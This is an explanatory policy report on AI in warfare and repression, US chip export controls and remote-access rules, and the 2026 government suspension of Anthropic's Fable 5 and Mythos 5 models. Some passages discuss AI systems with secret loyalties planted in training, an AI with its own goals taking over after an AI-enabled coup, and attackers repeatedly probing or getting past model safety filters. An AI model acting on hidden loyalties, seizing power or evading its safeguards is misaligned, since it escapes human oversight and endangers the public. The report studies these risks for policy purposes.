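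There is less public evidence about AI on the battlefield. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about AI and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from intelligence and targeting, for which armies already use AI. Their main examples are systems used in the war in Gaza, such as Lavender, which drew on personal data, made errors and, in their account, contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. Although these systems were not language models, Khlaaf and colleagues fear that commercial language models could spread the same practice, because developers train them on large amounts of personal information that could help an army choose targets. Most of their evidence for this is proposals and sales pitches to the American military.

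The known Chinese and Russian cases are also fairly modest. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at a Chinese military academy, had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models to answer military questions, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and that its computer contained an Nvidia module. Ukraine has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons, but it can also examine the wreckage. Russia does not need a frontier model to build more of these drones, because a small specialised model is enough to pick targets.

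### Ruling without cooperation

Even with all of these systems, a ruler still depends on the loyalty of officers, censors and soldiers. Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI could replace them too. That would remove the restraint Amodei described, which is that people may refuse inhumane orders. Strikes would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler might not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

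Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, for example because a president insists during a crisis that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. They could have a secret loyalty that someone built in during training and inspectors missed. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues warn mainly about company executives, heads of state and military officials, including those in established democracies. But an autocrat already in office could use the same methods to stop depending on the generals and party officials who keep him there.

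The argument depends on several assumptions:

- AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, persuasion and hacking.
- Robots become able to replace soldiers and manual workers completely.
- Governments and armies install these systems widely.
- The systems obey one person or a small group even when the orders are illegal.

Davidson and colleagues say that this requires AI far beyond that of 2025. It also requires more than AGI as usually defined, because the AI would have to do soldiers' work. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and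 that mass production could bring this below $1, but they accept that robots must first improve a lot. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, but no army has replaced its infantry with robots.

Davidson and colleagues think that even without robots, loyal AI in government offices could greatly strengthen surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents. This is the part of their argument closest to what China is already doing. The ruler would still need people to act on what the software finds.

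A ruler who dismissed those people would have to trust the AI instead. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, argues that seizing power this way would also make it very easy for an AI system with its own goals to take over, because the ruler could no longer readily use people to control it. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

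Trust would be a bigger problem for a government that gets its AI from abroad, as Russia, Iran and the Gulf monarchies largely do. Davidson and colleagues list foreign adversaries among those who might plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. A king who replaced his palace guard with imported machines would no longer have to fear his officers, but he would have to trust a foreign supplier, and perhaps that supplier's government. China's leaders could order their own companies to build the system, but they would still depend on the engineers who trained it.

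## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to control than models because few companies make them and officials can count them. Most of the best ones come from the American company Nvidia, which designs them in California and has TSMC make them in Taiwan. Before the United States restricted sales, Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

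The American controls work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods. A company needs a licence to export a listed chip if the destination country, the user or the intended use triggers a requirement. BIS can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, and it announces in advance how it will treat each kind. Under a "presumption of denial" it will almost always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" officials decide each application on its merits. BIS can therefore allow sales to a country by changing how it reviews applications, without taking the chips off the list.

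American law also applies to chips after they leave the factory. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology is a controlled item, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it remains controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server. A dealer in Turkey who resells that server to Russia needs an American licence. American officials cannot easily arrest the dealer, but they can cut off future supplies.

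### Four years of changing rules

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why the rule covered the whole country, not only its military. Under a policy called "military-civil fusion", China makes its best commercial AI technology available to the military, so a ban on sales to the military alone would have achieved little.

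The 2022 rule applied to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, since training a large model takes many chips working together. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS had relied too heavily on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make adjustable after the sale. BIS had also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

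In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

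1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both. A manufacturer therefore can't get a chip under the limit by quoting its speed on longer numbers. The 2023 limit was 4,800, less than a third of an H100's TPP, and was lower still for chips that were very powerful for their size. However, TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200, an upgraded H100 from 2024, has the same TPP but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models.

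The 2023 rule also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the restrictions by having chips delivered to its Singapore office.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule for the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

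- Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries had a national cap, equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, though data-centre operators that BIS had approved could buy more.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred.

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold given in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That is about five times the number used to train GPT-4. The control did not apply to published weights, which anyone could already download.

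Chip companies disliked the rule, and so did many governments in the second tier. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that officials had written it without formal consultation and with inaccurate data. Its members stood to lose sales, but the complaint about consultation was fair, because the rule would have rationed chips to most of the world. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

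The older controls stayed in place. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. But the 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, did not make clear whether renting chips to that entity counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they seemed to be free to rent them in a neighbouring country, an arrangement known as remote access.

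The administration then allowed some direct sales. President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the policy change in January. The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP that also stay under a limit on memory speed. These include the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X.

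The licences require a laboratory in the United States to test samples, and they limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Chinese buyer also has to check its own customers so that nobody on an American blacklist rents the chips, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. This last condition is the weakest, because a data centre in China would find it hard to refuse the Chinese army, and BIS would struggle to detect the rental.

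### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close the rental gap. It took effect when it was published three days later. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

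An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A restricted company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The arithmetic is simple:

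12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is not much computing power for training a model, but it is a lot for running one. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need a little over two years to do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. But 20 H100s have enough memory to hold one copy of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, so 750 could run 37 copies at once. A foreign police force could therefore rent a useful amount of computing power without reaching the threshold. Even if the force did reach it, the rule might not apply, because it is written for companies.

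A customer could also try to spread its rentals over several data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds up the access at "linked" centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole. A company would have to link ten sites to train one model across them, so they would count together, but it could leave them unlinked if it only wanted to run separate copies of a finished model.

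The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. It also has to look beyond direct customers, because the rule covers any intermediary that trains or supplies models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, so exporters gain nothing by not asking. Data centres also have a reason to keep good records, since one that can't account for its customers may not be able to buy chips.

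The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. That raises the number of countries subject to such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement for these five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

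The table applies these rules to invented sales of H200s. In each case, the data centre has no other restricted customers, and the buyer's new chips are a small part of it.

| Chips and destination | Who will use them | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to a Norwegian data centre | A Chinese company rents all 1,000 to train a chatbot | Yes: 15.8 million TPP |
| 1,000 to a Norwegian data centre | A Chinese company rents 400 and Norwegian companies the rest | No: 6.3 million TPP |
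| 1,000 to a Norwegian data centre | A Chinese online shop uses them only to recommend products | No, but BIS must get a report |
| 400 to a Malaysian company | The company itself | Yes: Malaysia is one of the five |
| 400 to an American company's site in Malaysia | The company itself | No, but BIS must get monthly reports |
| 1,000 to an American company's site in Malaysia | A Chinese company rents all 1,000 | Yes: American operators are not exempt from the rental rule |

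The online shop benefits from an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content or include models able to do so. But the same chips can do either job, so a customer could switch from one to the other without changing any hardware. BIS would rely on the data centre to notice and report the change.

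The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not said what happens to a centre that applies but has no answer by then, or how it will weigh applications, which it reviews case by case. The rule's effect will therefore depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

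BIS may not have the power to do all of this. It earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS itself supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law.

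BIS now argues that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It says the older rule already required a licence when a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Many of them will be surprised, given the earlier advice, so a court might be sympathetic to a data centre that BIS tried to punish for past rentals. The licence requirement for new chips looks less open to legal challenge, since BIS plainly has authority over hardware exports. A data centre that wants next year's chips also has a strong reason to comply with BIS's other requirements.

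The rule's unusual origin could also affect how BIS applies it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS may not have wanted the responsibility it now has for deciding on licences.

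Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States therefore no longer has a specific export control on the weights of the most capable closed models, even though it tries to stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 chips in Norway.

### How much gets through

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a permitted country, which then ships them to a restricted one, often with false paperwork. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme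 to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate how many chips have been smuggled to China. It counts them in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100 equivalent is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents that smugglers had diverted, or that had gone missing, by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that the true figure for China is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute.

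The range of smuggling estimates is wide enough to change the policy conclusion. Epoch AI's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million H100 equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end, which would be a serious gap in the controls, and more than half at the high end, which would make smuggling China's main source of compute.

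China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, because smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese ones. But countries also record goods in transit differently, so some of the $3.2 billion gap may not be contraband.

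Legal sales may soon matter more than smuggling. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures that a House of Representatives committee released in November 2026. Some of these chips may never arrive, because the buyer may cancel, the manufacturer may lack stock, or the Chinese government may discourage the purchase. If all of the chips were H200s and all of them arrived, they would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

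Rented chips are the hardest to count because they never enter China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent. Customers worldwide share these chips, so Chinese companies must use far less than the total. But a tenth of it would be 900,000, again more than the median estimate for smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting a path of least resistance for companies that can't import chips. A Chinese developer that rents in Malaysia takes no risk at customs, and until November 2026 it may well have believed it was obeying the law.

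### Slower models or faster chipmaking

Supporters of the controls point to how poor the Chinese alternatives have been. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch AI judged this too few to train frontier models, because many developers had to share the chips, which were often defective. The smuggling is also evidence for this view, since Chinese companies would not pay smugglers or rent servers abroad if they could easily buy equally good chips from Huawei.

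Opponents reply that the controls give Huawei customers it could not have won from Nvidia. In September 2023, less than a year after the first rule, Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The controls had aimed to keep China at 14 nanometres or above; smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's monthly capacity for such advanced chips would reach 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year.

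However, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a processor, and this memory is scarce in China and subject to US export controls too. The 2023 phone also does not show that the controls caused the progress. It takes years to develop a manufacturing process, so SMIC must have done much of the work before October 2022, and China had wanted its own chip industry long before then. The controls have probably made Chinese customers more willing to put up with faults in Huawei's products, which helps Huawei improve, but they also make it harder for Huawei to buy the machines and memory it needs to do so.

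The H200 decision rests on the opponents' argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to move to Huawei's. But the sales also give China chips that are still very good. IFP, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. The sales also may not hold Huawei back for long, because the Chinese government can limit imports whenever it thinks Huawei is ready.

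Over the past four years, the controls have probably slowed China's largest training runs, though smuggling and rental have reduced the effect. The best Chinese open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the best closed ones, so the delay has not been long. The controls are easier to defend as a limit on quantity. A country with fewer chips can still train one good model, but it can't run as many copies of it for its army, its hackers and its censors. Chinese factories may make up the shortfall in chips by the early 2030s, and nobody can yet say whether the controls will have made that happen sooner.

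Chip controls matter less for domestic repression. They won't do much about face recognition, because China built its networks before the first controls and the software needs far less computing power than a frontier model does. They might delay a system that uses a large language model to read every message in the country.

### Checks built into the chip

BIS usually learns that a chip has gone missing long after the sale, if at all. A location check would use the chip itself to show roughly where it is. In the most common proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the right reply within five milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot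 be in China. Smugglers can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so they can't make a distant chip look close.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software is optional, and smugglers will not install it. The company has opposed making location checks compulsory by law. One bill that would do so, the Chip Security Act, gained support in Congress in November 2026, and Reuters reported that legislators might add it to the annual defence bill.

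Even a compulsory location check would have limits. A chip that is cut off from the internet can't respond, so an official has to find out whether somebody has smuggled it or merely unplugged it. A skilled smuggler might also extract the secret code from one chip and use it to respond for another. The check would still help a lot with ordinary smuggling, in which a company in Malaysia claims to have servers that left for Shenzhen months ago. It would do nothing about remote access, where the chip is where it should be but the customer is in China, and customer records are the only defence.

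### Little effect on terrorist groups

Chip controls do almost nothing to stop terrorists from using AI. Boko Haram put its questions to models running on the AI companies' own chips, and a small open-weight model needs no controlled chips at all. A group that wanted to run a very large model could rent 20 H100s for an afternoon, which would be less than 3% of the threshold in the November rule. That rule applies to companies headquartered in particular countries, so it would not cover a terrorist cell anyway.

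Lower thresholds would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover a rental of 20 chips would also cover thousands of universities and small businesses, and the cell could use a smaller model instead.

The controls could still affect terrorists indirectly, through the models that other people publish. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who train them on chips they import, smuggle or rent. If the new rule leaves those developers with less computing power, the next models that armed groups can download may arrive later or be weaker. Any delay would last a few months at most, until somebody published the weights.

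## Controls on access to the models

A company that runs a closed model can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip seller loses control of a server once it leaves the warehouse. The company can also read what customers ask and keep its strongest models for people it has checked. These powers matter most against armed groups, which chip controls barely affect. In June 2026 the US government used them far more broadly when it ordered an AI company to stop serving foreigners without a licence.

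### Accounts, filters and vetted users

AI companies usually ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a means of payment. In April 2025 OpenAI also began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could build software on some of its most advanced models. The requirement makes it harder for a small group to open many accounts, or to open a new one after a ban. It does little to stop a lone attacker with no criminal record, who can use a real name, and even less to stop an intelligence service, which can issue genuine passports in false names.

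OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms from such countries, so a Chinese company could no longer sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Regional bans work against companies that do business openly, but they did not stop the Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. They also do not block Boko Haram, because AI companies sell accounts in Nigeria.

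Companies also monitor what customers do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, which the company released that June. Small AI systems called classifiers scan each conversation as it happens and block requests that look dangerous, such as a request to combine several software flaws into a working attack. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate customers.

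Suppose a filter receives 10 million requests, 100 of them from attackers. If it catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 1,000 would come from an attacker, so the company couldn't treat everyone it blocks as a suspect.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But dozens of blocked requests on the same subject make an account easy to notice, and the company may close it before any attempt succeeds. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason. A state can spread its attempts over thousands of accounts, while a small group would struggle to run more than a few.

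Under vetted access, a company makes a model available only to users it has approved. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards. It gave access only to partners in its Project Glasswing, who use the model to defend computer systems. An armed group has almost no chance of passing as a power grid operator, but a state could bribe an employee of an approved organisation, or break into its network and use the model from there.

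Vetting also keeps strong tools from some of the people who need protection. Woodward and Rogoyski point to research on organisations with old computer systems and little money, which face attackers equipped with AI but cannot use AI to defend themselves. A small hospital is more likely than a bank to be in this position, and less likely to be an approved partner. Woodward and Rogoyski think the same can happen to whole countries.

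### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

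On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Permanent residents did not count as foreign, but people on temporary visas did.

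Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It gave no exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The public still could not use Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

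The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time in the company's own tests. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had meanwhile also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

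### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the export-control office, sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

Mayer Brown considers two parts of the June letter new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, since the abandoned rule of January 2025 covered only weights, and it had never treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if those users received no technology or source code. A person in Paris who asks Fable a question receives an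 answer, while the weights stay on the server.

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing this, but knows of no precedent for extending the licence requirement to every foreigner in every country.

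American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether a chatbot's reply releases the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to say that it does, because the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology was not a release.

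The government could reply that access allows distillation, in which a user extracts part of what the model has learned by asking it enough questions. *Harvard Law Review* answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, which a computer runs, to something like the source code that programmers write. The export rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because someone might laboriously imitate the model from them.

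A narrower theory has better prospects. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The government could then object to an answer that gave a foreigner a working attack, but not to one about French grammar. Lutnick's letter named the two models without making this distinction. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

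Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute gave the government this power, and that Congress would have to grant it clearly. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. BIS's November rule on rented computing power avoids some of this legal objection because it requires licences for the chips.

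### Last resort or overreaction

The government's defenders say it had little choice. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the technique could give users the power of a working cyber weapon. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate.

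Anthropic says that the technique exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. Anthropic later gave the same task to weaker models, and several found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model.

If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep anything in Amazon's report from foreign attackers, because they could have got the same results by downloading Kimi. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its tests are specific enough for others to check. It adds that government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Officials could still reasonably have worried on 12 June that the same trick would unlock something worse. That worry justified a few days of testing, and perhaps a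 temporary limit on the hacking functions, but it hardly explains why users such as a Canadian lawyer had to stop using the model.

Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a point that applies to future orders as well: all software has flaws that need patching, so a government that recalls a model over any flaw could recall every model. Anthropic had said when it launched Fable that it expected people to find ways around some safeguards. A sensible standard would have to consider what a bypass lets an attacker do, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their draft scores a bypass on four things:

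- how far it takes the user beyond other available tools;
- how many kinds of attack it allows;
- how much skill and repetition it takes;
- how easily others could find it.

Some critics doubt the government's motives. EFF, a digital-rights group, says the administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic since the company resisted military demands for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Restricting one company is a poor way to keep a capability from China when other companies sell something similar, though this does not prove that the order was a punishment.

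The order also had little bearing on terrorists' use of AI. Former Boko Haram members described using ordinary chatbots, which stayed online. A state hacking group lost more, at least in principle, because Fable and Mythos were Anthropic's strongest tools. But it could still use another company's model, and Mythos had been available only to vetted partners even before the order.

### The reaction of allies

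The letter made no exception for allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, told his followers that a nation dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Euronews (2026). President Macron told other G7 leaders that the American reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

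In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the alarm. He argues that the order may have been a mistake, but that nobody aimed it at Europe. Americans also lost access, which supports his argument. Yet a European hospital or ministry that had built Fable into its work still lost it, whatever Lutnick intended, and could not know for how long.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Most countries could not train a frontier model even at that price, so they are more likely to turn to a Chinese open-weight model.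 CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban pushed customers toward such models. If so, the ban may have increased the use of models that Washington cannot control, although it was meant to protect American security.

The shutdown also contradicted the administration's ongoing effort to sell American AI abroad, as *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) describes. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) warns that such reversals undercut efforts to govern AI globally. Allies have less reason to adopt an American safety rule if they expect it to change within three weeks.

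### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to make such surprises less likely. It told federal agencies to design a way for developers to give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. According to Compliance Week, those agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The order also called for classified tests of models' hacking ability. Developers take part voluntarily, and Rasser stresses that the order expressly avoided requiring a licence or approval.

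HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review is, given what happened to Anthropic. A company that declines review now knows that the government may act after release, with a letter that takes effect immediately. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* goes further and calls the result a licensing system in practice, driven partly by suspicion that Chinese users could turn American models against American infrastructure.

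Rasser wants Congress to replace the improvised system with a permanent agency. It would review every frontier model over 30 days, largely while the developer did its own testing. If someone reported an urgent danger after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary limit, but would have to give written reasons within another 30 days. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards might require only a patch and closer monitoring. A more serious one could lead to restricted access, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

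The obvious weakness is a lack of staff and money. CAISI, the natural core of such an agency, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year. He concedes that CAISI depends on the Commerce Secretary, so his plan includes fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. Critics expect AI companies to gain influence over any such agency. Rasser answers that in June one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's product, with no public record of the evidence. Written findings and a right of appeal would at least let outsiders see when companies were exerting this kind of influence.

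A review by an American agency before models are released would help more against armed groups than against China. The agency could delay a dangerous function until the safeguards worked, and terrorists who depend on commercial accounts could not use it until then. A state that trains its own models, as China does, would not have to wait for the review, and it could also steal an American model before the review was over.

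### Stealing weights and copying answers

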